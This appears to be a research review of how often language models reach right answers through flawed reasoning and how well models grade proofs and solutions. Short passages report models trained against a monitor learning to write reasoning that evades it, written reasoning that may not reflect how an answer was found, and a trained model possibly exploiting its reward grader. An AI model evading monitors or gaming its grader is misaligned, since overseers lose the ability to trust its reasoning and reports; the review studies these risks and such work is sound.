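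Yeadon and colleagues, a group led from Durham University, produced the most careful labels. In September 2026 they examined 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They chose questions that needed several steps of reasoning and were not multiple choice, which makes lucky guesses less likely. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every question once, in numbered steps.

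The researchers labelled the final answer and the first false step separately. Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions. Independently, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled all of them, GPT-5.5 challenged those labels and produced its own, and Claude gave a final verdict. The lead author settled disagreements between the physicists' and the models' labels without seeing which were which.

In a pilot, six people read the same 18 solutions. Any two of them agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the answer was right and 85.9% of the time on whether the reasoning contained an error. They agreed on the exact step containing the error only 43.4% of the time, or 64.3% if neighbouring steps counted as a match. A count of flawed solutions is therefore more reliable than a claim about where they went wrong. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which raters agreed on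 whether a model's answer was right but not on why the model had failed.

The final labels for the physics solutions were:

| | No false step | At least one false step |
|---|---|---|
| **Final answer right** | 130 | 24 |
| **Final answer wrong** | 0 | 83 |

Of the 154 right answers, 24 (16%) had an error in the solution. Yeadon and colleagues then sorted these 24 by the role the error played.

| Role of the error | Solutions | Example |
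|---|---|---|
| In an abandoned approach, or corrected later | 8 | The model says that a matrix has rank 1, then calculates the right rank |
| In a side remark | 7 | The model misdescribes the phase of a wave when the question asks for its amplitude |
| In a calculation, without changing the result | 7 | The same wrong factor of 1 or −1 appears twice and cancels |
| Load-bearing | 2 | The model argues from the wrong quantity |

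In only two of the 154 right answers (1.3%) did the argument for the answer depend on an error. With so few cases, the true rate on similar questions could plausibly be from 0.4% to 5%.

One of the two was about a violin. The question asked which parameters of a model of the instrument change when a player puts a mute on the bridge, and whether the last one in the group (μ, a₂, f₂) goes up or down. The AI answered "down" because the amplitude a₂ falls. But the last parameter is f₂, a resonance frequency, so the argument was about the wrong quantity. The answer was still right because the mute's extra mass lowers f₂ too. With only two possible directions, an irrelevant argument had a good chance of leading to the right answer.

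In the other case, the model had to count the values below 14 in a list. Its reasoning included a false claim that two of the values were identical. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, both below 14, so the count was still right.

The 16% is less certain than the split between right and wrong answers. The physicists and the AI labellers agreed on whether there was an error in only 79.3% of the solutions that both had labelled, and the lead author had to decide the label for 16 of the 24 solutions counted as flawed. The labellers also knew the reference answers, which may have made them less suspicious of solutions that ended correctly. But ignoring errors that the model later abandoned or corrected would lower the count of flawed solutions from 24 to 16, or 10%.

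On these questions, the final answer was a good guide to whether the reasoning was sound. Rejecting every solution with a wrong answer would have caught 83 of the 107 flawed ones (78%) and rejected no sound ones. The other 24 reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, which makes them harder to catch, and Yeadon and colleagues later used them to test language models as checkers.

### Why other studies find more

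*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) reports much higher rates of flawed reasoning behind right answers for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered school mathematics problems, science questions and questions that require combining several facts. The reasoning was flawed in 50% of Mistral-7B's right answers, 55% of Llama-3-8B's and 69% of Qwen-2.5-7B's.

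Three language models scored each step 1, 0.5 or 0, and Advani called a solution flawed if its steps averaged below 0.8. Under this rule, a longer solution can pass with an error that would make a shorter one flawed, so a long enough version of the violin solution would have passed. One wrong step out of four gives an average of 0.75, which counts as flawed, but one out of ten gives 0.9, which passes even if everything else depends on that step.

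The three judges agreed fairly well with each other (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.657 on 500 steps), but they could still all tend to reject acceptable steps. For example, if 16% of solutions were flawed, and the judges caught 80% of those but also rejected 40% of the sound ones, they would mark 46% of all solutions as flawed.

A comparison with human marking suggests that something like this happened. Advani's rate for Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, the school mathematics set, is 59%, so even if the model had answered every question correctly, only 41% of its responses could have been both right and sound. In a study by Song and colleagues, trained students read solutions by a Llama 3 model of the same size to 300 GSM8K problems in multiple-choice form, and found every step correct in 81% of them. The two studies used different prompts, and each student marked a separate share of the outputs,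 but neither seems likely to explain so large a gap.

Small models may still reach right answers through faulty reasoning more often than large ones. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) finds that the gap between right answers and right reasoning shrinks for the best and largest models. It cites one earlier study with a gap of about 16 percentage points, and another in which the gap grew with model size. The 2026 paper suggests that the best models rely less on superficial patterns.

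Even within one set of solutions, the measured rate of flawed reasoning depends heavily on what counts as a flaw. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) used a panel of models to look for defects in solutions by Nemotron 3 Super, an open model, to the 2026 AIME, an American school contest with whole-number answers. Solutions with the right answer had 0.99 defects on average, but only 0.17 fatal ones, so at most 17% of them contained a fatal defect, and fewer if some contained several. Solutions with a wrong answer averaged 4.86 defects, 2.31 of them fatal.

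Strong models also produce right answers by methods that an expert wouldn't accept. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) used an automatic detector to look for such shortcuts in solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The detector flagged 31% of solutions in mathematics, 13% in physics and 21% in chemistry. People with doctorates then labelled 300 solutions without seeing the detector's verdicts. Their labels showed how often flagged solutions had no shortcut and how often unflagged ones did. Correcting for those errors raised the rates to about 37%, 22% and 38%.

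These rates don't necessarily conflict with the Durham figure of two in 154, because the Durham rules count only false claims as errors and accept plausible claims without full justification. A model that works out three small cases and infers the general formula from the pattern has taken a shortcut, but it may not have written anything false. A test of whether models can derive a result would rightly count that shortcut as an error.

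| Study | Solutions | Judges | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeadon and colleagues | Strong models, hard physics | Physicists and models, then the lead author | A load-bearing false step | 1% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | The same | The same | Any false step | 16% |
| *Reasoning Jury* | Nemotron 3 Super, school contest | A panel of models | A fatal defect | At most 17% |
| *Right Answer, Wrong Method* | Strong models, mathematics and science | A detector, corrected with expert labels | A shortcut | 22–38% |
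| Advani | Small models, easier questions | Three models | An average step score below 0.8 | 50–69% |

The rate depends on how faulty reasoning is defined, so any quoted figure needs its definition. For current frontier models on questions that are hard to guess, it seems fair to expect that roughly one right answer in six contains a false statement, but that only a few per cent contain one the answer depends on. The share of right answers without a proper derivation may be much higher.

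### Olympiad answers and proofs

Some mathematics contests grade only a final number, while others grade a full proof. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has six problems worth seven points each, and a correct value without a valid argument earns little. In 2025, models did much better on short answers than on proofs, but the best models were already narrowing that gap. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five problems that July, scoring 35 of 42 points. IMO officials certified Google DeepMind's score, while OpenAI had former medallists mark its proofs.

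A year later, the best systems scored at or near the top of both scales. Systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu achieved perfect scores on the 2026 IMO, according to ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026). Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues report in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) that models now do very well on both kinds of contest problem. They run MathArena, a platform that tests models on mathematics, and have retired all its contest benchmarks, including the proof-based ones, partly because the tests had become too easy to separate the best models.

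The gap hasn't closed for every model. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a Nemotron system that officially scored 30 points at the 2026 IMO, one more than a gold medal required. It earned full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. The system's own checks had passed all six proofs, and a separate panel of models also gave too much credit to the proofs for Problems 3 and 6.

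*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) gives results for five models on the same six problems. Claude Fable 5 solved all six, but none of the other models solved Problem 3 in any of 18 runs. The markers gave seven points for a complete argument and none if an essential step lacked a proof. By that rule, the Nemotron system would have had 28 points and missed the gold-medal cutoff. Comparisons of proof scores from different projects therefore have to account for each project's rules for partial credit.

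On research-level problems, models still find correct final answers much more often than correct proofs. MathArena's September 2026 questions came from recent papers. GPT-6.1 Sol, the platform's leading model, gave the right final answer to 91.5% of one set but proved only 35.8% of the statements in another. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 82.1% and 47.2%. These figures overstate the gap, because the proofs had to be in Lean, which is harder than writing an ordinary proof, and the two sets contain different problems.

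Strong models have also become more likely to report when they can't prove something. Dekoninck and colleagues ask models to prove false statements. In the August 2026 edition, GPT-6 Astra never claimed a proof in 168 responses. It identified the statement as false in 77 and said it couldn't prove it in the other 91. On the short-answer questions, it presented all 13 of its wrong answers as guesses. A program that checks only the final answer would miss that warning. Open models did worse, and none beat the score for always declining to answer.

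### When the text is better than the recorded answer

The written reasoning can also be more accurate than the result that a program reads. Yang and Wang found a clear case in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem* (October 2026). They gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with one solvable problem and one that described something physically impossible. Two independent numerical methods confirmed every answer. Each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt didn't mention that a problem might be flawed.

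In one pair, a loaded beam lies on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. The loads lift the beam's left end by 3.49 mm, but the flawed version includes a gauge reading of 2.84 mm downwards. Claude Fable 5.1 pointed out the contradiction, set the reading aside, solved the rest of the problem correctly and returned "solved".

Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of 90 flawed problems. The models stated the flaw in all 12 replies, and in 11 they went on to solve a corrected problem. An engineer reading those replies would have seen the warning, but software reading only the status would have missed it. In five of the 11, the correction appeared only in the prose, so software that read the structured reason field would also have missed the correction.

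Other models made worse errors. In eight of its 23 misses, Claude Opus 4.8 stated the flaw in the problem, but in five of those eight it still gave numbers for the impossible situation. In 14 of the 30 problems, Claude Sonnet 5 made the check that should have exposed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion from the result.

The label "cannot solve" fits poorly when a model has repaired and solved the problem, so Yang and Wang retested four models with a "flawed" status instead. They also asked for the type of defect and a reason. The table shows results with the old status field first, then the new one.

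| Model | Pairs | Flawed problems rejected | Valid problems solved | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30 | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30 | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16 | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 |

The new field helped most where the old one had failed, but three models solved fewer valid problems with it. Opus 4.8 had often not mentioned the flaw before, so the new field may have prompted the models to look for defects as well as letting them report one.

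The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. Opus 5 had rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed problems in three earlier runs with the old field, and Yang and Wang couldn't explain the drop to 12. Eight of the 12 misses by the recent models involved the beam and its gauge, where it is natural to ignore one bad reading. Language models, not engineers, judged whether a reply stated the flaw, although numerical checks confirmed which problem it had solved.

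### Wrong answers with mostly sound work

Simpler mismatches between reasoning and answer also occur. In multiple-choice tests of models from 2024, Song and colleagues found cases where a model calculated correctly but then chose the wrong option, sometimes because it made a mistake converting a unit or a decimal. GPT-4o sometimes finished its reasoning without choosing an option. Graded against an answer key, these responses score the same as ones that show no understanding of how to solve the problem.

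Only a minority of wrong answers seem to come with sound reasoning. None of the 83 wrong answers in the Durham data came with error-free reasoning. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models on 60 graduate economics problems and used another model to compare each response with a full reference solution. When the prompt asked for an explanation, 62.2% of the final answers were right and 85.9% followed from the work shown. Even if every right answer followed from its work, at least 23.7% of all answers were wrong and also followed from theirs. That is about 63% of the wrong answers.

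Adding an irrelevant passage to the problems lowered the share of right answers to 49.1%, but 84.6% of answers still followed from the models' written reasoning. The passage had mostly led models into a different, coherent argument. Comparing answers with the answer key catches this kind of failure, which a reader who checks only for coherence would miss.

A solution with one false step can still be mostly sound. If a model misreads a falling stone's height as 45 metres but applies the right formula, it will answer 3 seconds, and every later step will follow correctly. A teacher would probably give most of the marks. Grading against an answer key gives none, which is reasonable if someone is going to use the result, but it understates how much of the physics the model got right. Grading by the first false step doesn't fix this, because it treats misreading the height like using a wrong law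 of motion.

### Whether the text shows how the model found the answer

A model may write a flawless derivation but reach its answer some other way. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Even a bad argument is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

The order of the text sometimes shows that a right answer didn't come from sound reasoning. Song and colleagues found that models given true-or-false questions often chose an answer before they wrote any reasoning. Gemma 7B, a small model, chose correctly on 98% of the mathematics questions whose answer was "true", but its reasoning was right on only 57% of them. When the answer was "false", it chose correctly only 10% of the time. It mostly answered "true", and the reasoning that followed had little to do with the choice.

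Advani's example of a flawed solution raises the same suspicion. Asked for 15% of 80, the model multiplies 80 by 0.2 and gets 12. But 80 × 0.2 is 16, so the calculation shown can't have produced the right answer. A reader can't tell from the text alone whether the model made two errors that happened to cancel or knew the answer and wrote a calculation around it.

Stronger evidence comes from changing what the model sees and checking whether its reasoning reflects the change. MonitorBench, a 2026 benchmark cited by Yeadon and colleagues, does this. Reading the reasoning revealed less when a planted hint mainly affected the final answer than when an added condition shaped the intermediate steps. This suggests that written reasoning is more informative when the model needs those steps to get the answer than when it could have answered without them.

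Yeadon and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, which found that models penalised during training for what a monitor detects in their reasoning learn to write reasoning that evades the monitor. A high score for written reasoning could therefore mean that a model reasons well or that it has learned to write what the grader rewards.

The Durham labels can't resolve this. The prompt asked for a complete solution in numbered steps, but many current models work through a problem in separate text before writing the reply users see. The numbered steps may therefore be a tidied account of an answer the model had already found. This hardly matters for a proof, because a valid proof establishes its result however the model came to write it. It matters much more for predicting how a model will behave on a new question, because a sound explanation of the last answer is only indirect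 evidence of that.

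## Grading written reasoning with a language model

A language model can grade an olympiad proof for less than a cent, while experts need between half an hour and twelve hours per solution. The model's agreement with the experts depends on the kind of proof and on what the testers show the model.

### Ways to set up the grader

The simplest method has the model read the whole solution and return one score. It usually gets a rubric, a reference proof or both. The rubrics in Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, have three parts: checkpoints that earn points, claims that earn nothing, and deductions. A rubric of this type for the falling stone could look like this:

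```
Checkpoints (7 points)
  3   Relates height and time: h = gt²/2
  2   Solves for t: t = √(2h/g)
  2   Substitutes the values and gets 2 s
No credit
      The right number from an invalid formula
Deductions
  -1  Unit missing
```

A response that used t = h/g and reported 2 s would get 0 here, even though its final answer matches the answer key. The grader also needs to allow other valid methods. For example, a response could find the impact speed from conservation of energy and divide it by g, which skips the first checkpoint but should still earn its points. Qu and colleagues instruct the grader to award equivalent credit in such cases.

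A grader can instead look for the first false step. The checkers that Yeadon and colleagues tested received a solution with numbered steps and reported whether it contained an error, along with the number of the first false step, a confidence from 0 to 100, and a one-sentence reason. Unlike a total score, the step number shows a human reader where to look.

Checkers did slightly worse when they saw a solution one step at a time than when they saw it whole. Yeadon and colleagues measure performance by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of sound solutions passed, so guessing scores 0.5. Their checkers averaged 0.637 with the whole solution and 0.614 step by step. One likely reason is that checking each step separately gives more chances for a false alarm. A checker that wrongly flags 5% of sound steps will flag 40% of sound ten-step solutions.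 The stepwise checkers also couldn't see later steps, so the experiment doesn't show how much each difference mattered.

The last option is to run several graders and combine their verdicts by vote, which works with either kind of grading.

### How much structure a rubric needs

More elaborate rubrics don't seem to make grading more accurate. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, 2026) compared five ways of applying a rubric, measuring the average gap between the model's score and the experts' as a percentage of the scale. It tested them on school essays, biology answers, logs of AI agents ordering DNA, and replies to harmful requests, so the results may not carry over to proofs.

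Putting the whole rubric into a single instruction generally matched or beat the other methods. GPT-4.1's scores were off by 4% to 13% of the scale this way, depending on the test. On two of the tests, graders using this method had errors 9 to 25 points lower than a baseline grader's. The larger gains were over Prometheus, a grading model built on a much older language model, so they are due as much to the choice of baseline as to the method.

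Splitting the rubric into weighted sub-criteria raised GPT-4.1's error on the harmful requests from 9.8% to 23.5%. Asking about one item at a time seemed to help smaller models with the biology answers, but not GPT-4.1, and the differences were within the margin of error.

Having software rewrite the instruction worked worst on the DNA logs, where four of the five models had the same error, 18.8%, and identical test statistics. This is unlikely to happen by chance across 70 logs. The rewritten instruction may have made all four models return one fixed score, in which case the result is weak evidence against rewriting instructions in general.

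RAND recruited three people without special training to grade essays. Their average error was about 3 points higher than GPT-4.1's, and RAND estimates that they cost over a thousand times as much. Three people are a small sample, though, and the result doesn't show how GPT-4.1 compares with expert graders.

### Cheap graders on olympiad proofs

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, August 2026) provides the best evidence on the cost of grading proofs. It uses IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 attempted proofs of 30 olympiad-style problems. An expert scored each attempt from 0 to 7, and Grayzel counted 6 or more as a pass. The automated graders saw the problem, a reference proof, the attempt and a general rubric, but not the marking scheme for that problem.

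Three cheap open models and two expensive ones graded the same sample of 200 proofs.

| Grader | Same pass/fail decision as the expert | Cost for 200 proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | $0.70 |
| Majority of the three cheap models | 85.5% | $1.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default setting | 84.0% | $7.07 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | $0.71 |
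| Fail every proof | 71.5% | $0 |

Apart from Gemma, the cheap graders cost between 4 and 100 times less than the expensive ones and agreed with the experts about as often. Given the sample size, they were probably no more than five points worse, but the sample is too small to rank them. GPT-OSS-120B did best here, while DeepSeek did best among the single models when the cheap graders marked all 1,000 proofs. Agreement looks high partly because most of the proofs were bad, as the last row shows.

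The expensive models did track the experts' scores somewhat better across the whole scale, so they may still be worth the money when a test needs graded marks and not just a pass or fail.

### Majority or unanimity

With three graders, a proof can pass if at least two accept it or only if all three do. The choice makes little difference to overall agreement (86.3% by majority and 87.9% by unanimity on the full set), but it changes the type of mistake the graders make. The counts below are calculated from Grayzel's published precision and recall, with the experts' verdicts taken as correct.

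| Rule | Good proofs accepted, of 341 | Bad proofs accepted, of 659 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three must pass it | 265 | 45 | 0.855 | 0.777 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone | 277 | 63 | 0.815 | 0.812 |
| Majority | 311 | 107 | 0.744 | 0.912 |
| GPT-OSS-120B alone | 303 | 120 | 0.716 | 0.889 |
| Gemma-4-31B alone | 325 | 183 | 0.640 | 0.953 |

Requiring unanimity instead of a majority rejects 62 more bad proofs but also 46 more good ones. That is worthwhile if nobody will read the accepted proofs again, or if they will serve as training data. If a specialist will read them anyway, the majority rule makes more sense because it rejects only 30 good proofs, although the specialist then has 418 proofs to read instead of 310.

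The better rule also depends on what share of the proofs are good. Compared with the majority rule, unanimity rejects an extra 13.5% of the good proofs and an extra 9.4% of the bad ones. If both kinds of mistake count equally and these rates hold, unanimity makes fewer mistakes only when less than about 41% of the proofs are good. If a strong model wrote 1,000 proofs and 800 were good, unanimity would make about 190 mistakes and the majority rule about 100.

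The unanimity rule also works with fewer than three graders. Gemma is so lenient that dropping it changed the verdict on just one of the 1,000 proofs. Running GPT-OSS-120B three times and requiring all three runs to pass a proof worked nearly as well as using different models. On the 200-proof sample, this raised its agreement with the experts from an average of 85.1% to 88.8%.

Before grading 600 proofs not used in any earlier analysis, Grayzel predicted that unanimity would beat the other voting rules. It only tied with them, but it again had the highest precision. On ProofBench, a separate set of 435 proofs, it also had the highest precision, 0.887, but its recall was only 0.585. DeepSeek was much stricter on that set, and Gemma went from the worst single grader to the best. The trade-off between precision and recall goes in the same direction on new kinds of proof, but its size changes,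 so a tester has to check the graders again on each one.

Some of the mistakes come from the scoring scale. The graders could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they had to round a proof worth 5 up to a pass or down to a 1. Of the 45 bad proofs that all three accepted, 32 had an expert score of 4 or 5. A finer scale might have prevented some of these errors, though experts also differ on how much a proof can leave out. When GPT-5.5 regraded 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing any scores, it agreed with the expert on 22 and with the cheap graders on 18.

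### The gap on university proofs

Models did much worse at grading the university-level proofs in QEDBench. Gonzalez and colleagues had seven models grade the solutions their experts had already marked. The table shows three of the seven, including the most lenient, Llama 4 Maverick.

| Grader | Proofs passed | Experts' fails that it passed |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 67.7% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% |
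| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% |

DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the experts' pass rate, but partly because its errors offset each other. It passed about 40% of the proofs that the experts failed and rejected 12.3% of those they passed. GPT-5.2 Pro was the better grader, and its pass rate implies that it accepted about 91% of the proofs that the experts passed. That gives it a Youden's index of about 0.53, so if its error rates were the same for every model, a true difference of 10 points between two models would appear as about 5.

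The graders' bias also varied by subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick gave scores that averaged 0.36 higher than the experts' on a scale from 0 to 1. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 gave scores about 0.15 lower than the experts', probably because they penalized answers for omitting routine steps that a specialist would leave out. A single correction for leniency would therefore make scores in some subjects less accurate.

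Changing the rubric made little difference to how closely GPT-5.2 Pro's scores matched the experts'. The correlation was 0.69 under a rubric for specialists and 0.67 under one that penalised advanced theorems used without proof. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that the model's own standard of rigour affects its scores more than its instructions do. However, the experts had marked only by the specialist rubric, so there was no reason to expect the other one to improve the match.

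GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38% of the failed proofs in QEDBench, while three cheap models, by majority vote, passed only 16% in IMO-GradingBench. This is partly because the cheap models had a reference proof and olympiad problems have better established marking standards. The QEDBench experts also sometimes deducted points for omissions that their rubric allowed, so some of the 38% may reflect strict experts more than a lenient model.

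### What happens when the checker sees the answer

Testers often also give the grader the correct final answer. To test the effect, Yeadon and colleagues had eight models check the 237 labelled physics solutions, first without the answer and then with it. The second time, they told the models that the answer was known to be correct but warned that a solution can reach it through a false step.

The last column of the table is for a simple program that reads only a solution's final answer and flags the solution if that answer differs from the correct one.

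| | Checkers without the answer | Checkers with the answer | Comparing answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.796 | 0.888 |
| Share of flawed solutions flagged | 0.619 | 0.836 | 0.776 |
| Share of sound solutions passed | 0.655 | 0.757 | 1.000 |
| Named the first false step exactly | 0.261 | 0.379 | 0 |

Giving the checkers the correct answer seems to make them much better, but they still score lower than a program that checks only the final answer. The program scores well because most of the flawed solutions, and none of the sound ones, have wrong answers.

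Seeing the reference answer raised the share of flawed solutions that checkers flagged by 0.299 when the final answer was wrong. The share changed by −0.083 (95% interval −0.196 to +0.030) for solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. The checkers therefore improved only where comparing the answers was enough to reveal an error. The second group had 24 solutions, too few to show whether seeing the reference answer made detection worse or left it unchanged.

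Most of those 24 errors were harmless, so a lenient reader might excuse a checker for passing them. For the two errors that the rest of the reasoning depended on, the average share flagged fell from 0.88 to 0.56 when the checkers saw the answer. That drop is worrying, but two errors are far too few to generalise from.

The checkers' accuracy also varied widely. Without the answer, Claude Fable 5 reached a balanced accuracy of 0.844, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.525 because it flagged 94.5% of all solutions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had graded olympiad proofs well for Grayzel, but in that task it had a reference proof and could ignore small errors. Here it had to report any false statement without a reference proof.

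### The swap test

The comparison above involves different solutions, and those with wrong answers may have more obvious errors. Yeadon and colleagues therefore kept each solution the same and changed only the answer that the instruction described as correct. They tested seven of the eight checkers this way.

First they took 82 solutions with faulty reasoning and wrong answers, and told the checkers that each solution's wrong answer was correct. The share of solutions flagged was 0.659 lower than when the checkers saw the true answer. It was also 0.389 lower than when the checkers saw no answer, so the lack of the true answer doesn't explain the whole drop.

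Then they took 50 sound solutions and told the checker that a wrong answer, written by another model, was correct. The share of solutions it flagged rose by 58 percentage points. Because the solutions did not match the supplied answer, the checker had in effect been told that they contained an error. In 82.9% of the newly flagged cases, it blamed a sound step in the middle of the argument rather than the conclusion.

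The false answers even led checkers to pass solutions whose errors they had found on their own. In 177 cases, a checker had correctly identified the step with the error without seeing any answer. When shown the true answer, it passed only 2 of these solutions, but when shown the solution's own wrong answer presented as correct, it passed 98.

Stronger checkers were no less likely to be misled by a wrong answer. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of the flawed solutions when it was given no answer, but 19% when the instruction endorsed the wrong one. In short-answer grading, by contrast, some graders relied on their own knowledge even when testers swapped the reference answer. The results probably differ because the checkers here could rarely answer such hard physics questions themselves.

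Relying on a trustworthy key is reasonable in itself. Of all 237 solutions, 45% contained an error, but only 16% of those with the right answer did. A checker that learns the answer is right should therefore judge an error less likely. If the only goal is to sort these solutions into sound and flawed, using the key helps.

Giving the checker the answer key spoils a test of whether it can follow an argument, because it can compare final answers instead, which a simple program already does. A high score with the key is therefore weak evidence of how well the checker would judge right answers with faulty reasoning, or a proof with no short answer to compare. A faulty key makes the problem worse because it accidentally recreates the swap test whenever a model makes the same mistake as the expert.

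Yeadon and colleagues recommend always including a run in which the checker doesn't see the answer, and reporting results separately for solutions with right and wrong answers. A tester who also wants to use the key can record the checker's verdict first and compare the final answers afterwards. Showing the checker the answer and letting it revise its verdict is less safe. When checkers did this, they flagged 94% of the wrong-answer solutions they had previously passed, but only 18% of the right-answer solutions with errors.

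### Noticing an error and naming it

A checker can reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason, and an accept-or-reject score counts that as a success. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 separately on detecting flawed reasoning and on explaining the flaw. In one test, the models read arguments about whether a computer program was correct. The best F1 score for telling good arguments from bad was 0.970, but the best model explained the actual flaw in only 76.8% of the bad ones.

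The hardest cases were arguments with the right verdict on the program but an incorrect description of what was wrong with it. The best model identified the flaw in 40.1% of these, and human programmers in 26.4%. Since the programmers did so badly, some cases were probably ambiguous. Another language model decided whether two descriptions of a flaw matched, which adds some error.

The physics checkers had similar trouble. Even when given the correct answer, they identified the exact first false step in only 38% of the flawed solutions. They flagged a step after the true first error in 35% of flawed solutions with the answer, up from 21% without it, which would fit a checker that starts from the wrong conclusion and works backwards. People often disagree about the exact step too, so a checker's explanation is best used as a starting point for reading the solution.

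### Grading without a reference

A new research problem may have no reference proof or known answer. Grayzel cites a study of this situation in which cheap graders were about 10% less accurate than expensive ones, but the two were equally accurate when given a reference. The reference probably supplies much of what a cheap model can't work out itself.

Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, proposed a different approach in February 2026. They judge a solution by whether it helps a model solve related problems:

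1. Experts write one or two questions that need the same method as the original, and record the answers.
2. A model receives the original question and one candidate solution as a worked example, then tries a related question.
3. It makes 64 attempts, and a program checks the final answers.
4. The candidate's score is the share of attempts that succeed.

Suppose nobody knew how long the stone takes to fall 20 metres, and two solutions used the formulas t = √(2h/g) and t = h/g. Both give 2 s. If the related question is about a 45-metre fall, a model that copies the first solution's formula gets the right answer of 3 s, while one that copies the second gets 4.5 s. Testing solutions on related questions can therefore reveal a faulty argument behind a right answer.

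A real model could already use the formula correctly despite the bad example, so both solutions would score close to 100%. The related questions have to be hard enough that the model needs a good example to solve them, but not so hard that it fails even with one.

Son and colleagues tested the method on research-level mathematics, using nine model-written solutions to each original problem, four right and five wrong. GPT-OSS-120B's top choice was right 67.2% of the time when it judged solutions directly and 76.3% with the new method. The chance that a right solution scored higher than a wrong one rose from 71.4% to 79.6%. Both methods used 64 attempts per solution, so the gain didn't come from extra computation.

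The two methods differed most on solutions written by human experts. Direct judging scored the expert's solution above the average wrong one in only 48.6% of problems, while the new method did so in 82.9%. Experts often write tersely, and Son and colleagues suggest that models give too much credit to length and conventional layout. Many of the wrong solutions that direct judging overrated looked polished but left out the steps a reader would need to check.

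On easier contest problems, direct judging was better. With the smaller GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the top choice from direct judging was right 93.5% of the time, compared with 85.6% for the new method.

The approach also needs an answer key for the related questions. Experts received about $600 for each set of a problem, related questions and solutions. Models can write the related questions instead. The new method still did better than direct judging on graduate-level problems made this way, but models had also labelled the solutions in that test. The method only compares candidates, so it can't show whether the best one is right.

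### Training against a proof grader

A grader that scores proofs can also supply rewards in training. Qu and colleagues used one to train QED-Nano, a model with only 4 billion parameters, on about 5,000 olympiad-style problems. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and GPT-OSS-20B used that scheme to score every attempt from 0 to 7.

The researchers chose the grader by how well it ranked different attempts at the same problem. GRPO uses only each score's difference from the average for that problem, so a grader that gives every attempt one point too many does no harm. They therefore subtracted that average before comparing a grader's scores with trusted ones. On 438 solutions marked by people, telling the grader to follow the marking scheme strictly reduced the typical gap from 1.43 points to 1.21.

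On another set of solutions, adding a reference proof made the grader slightly worse, raising the gap from 1.19 to 1.26. This doesn't conflict with the evidence that references help, because the grader already had a detailed marking scheme for each problem, which Grayzel's graders lacked, and the trusted scores on that set came from Gemini 3 Pro rather than people.

QED-Nano learned from proofs by a much larger model before it was trained with rewards. This training raised its score on ProofBench from 33.3% to 44.9%, but its score on IMO-ProofBench, another set of olympiad proofs, rose only from 39.5% to 40.0%. Its accuracy on short-answer olympiad questions rose from 57.5% to 67.5%, although the training included no questions of that type.

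The model could learn to get high marks from the grader without proving anything. Gemini 3 Pro marked the two proof tests, so the gain on ProofBench can't come only from exploiting quirks of GPT-OSS-20B, the grader used in training. But Gemini also wrote the marking schemes used in training, and both graders could overrate the same kind of bad proof.

An experienced member of the team therefore read a sample of the proofs and found no clear evidence that the model was exploiting the grader. The reader agreed with Gemini on most problems, though Gemini was sometimes a little generous. They disagreed strongly only on a long calculation for a 2025 IMO problem, which the reader rejected because it had an algebraic error and too many gaps. One person reading a sample could miss a rare way of exploiting the grader, and longer training would give the model more chances to find one.

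Selecting for rigour can also reduce the number of right answers. Qu and colleagues tried a procedure in which QED-Nano wrote several solutions, graded them for rigour and revised the best ones. This improved its proofs but lowered its accuracy on short-answer questions from 66.3% to 58.3%. The procedure rejected solutions that skipped steps but reached the right answer, and replaced them with solutions that looked more rigorous but were sometimes wrong. With GPT-OSS-20B, the same procedure raised accuracy from 61.5% to 69.8%.

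## Having a program check the reasoning

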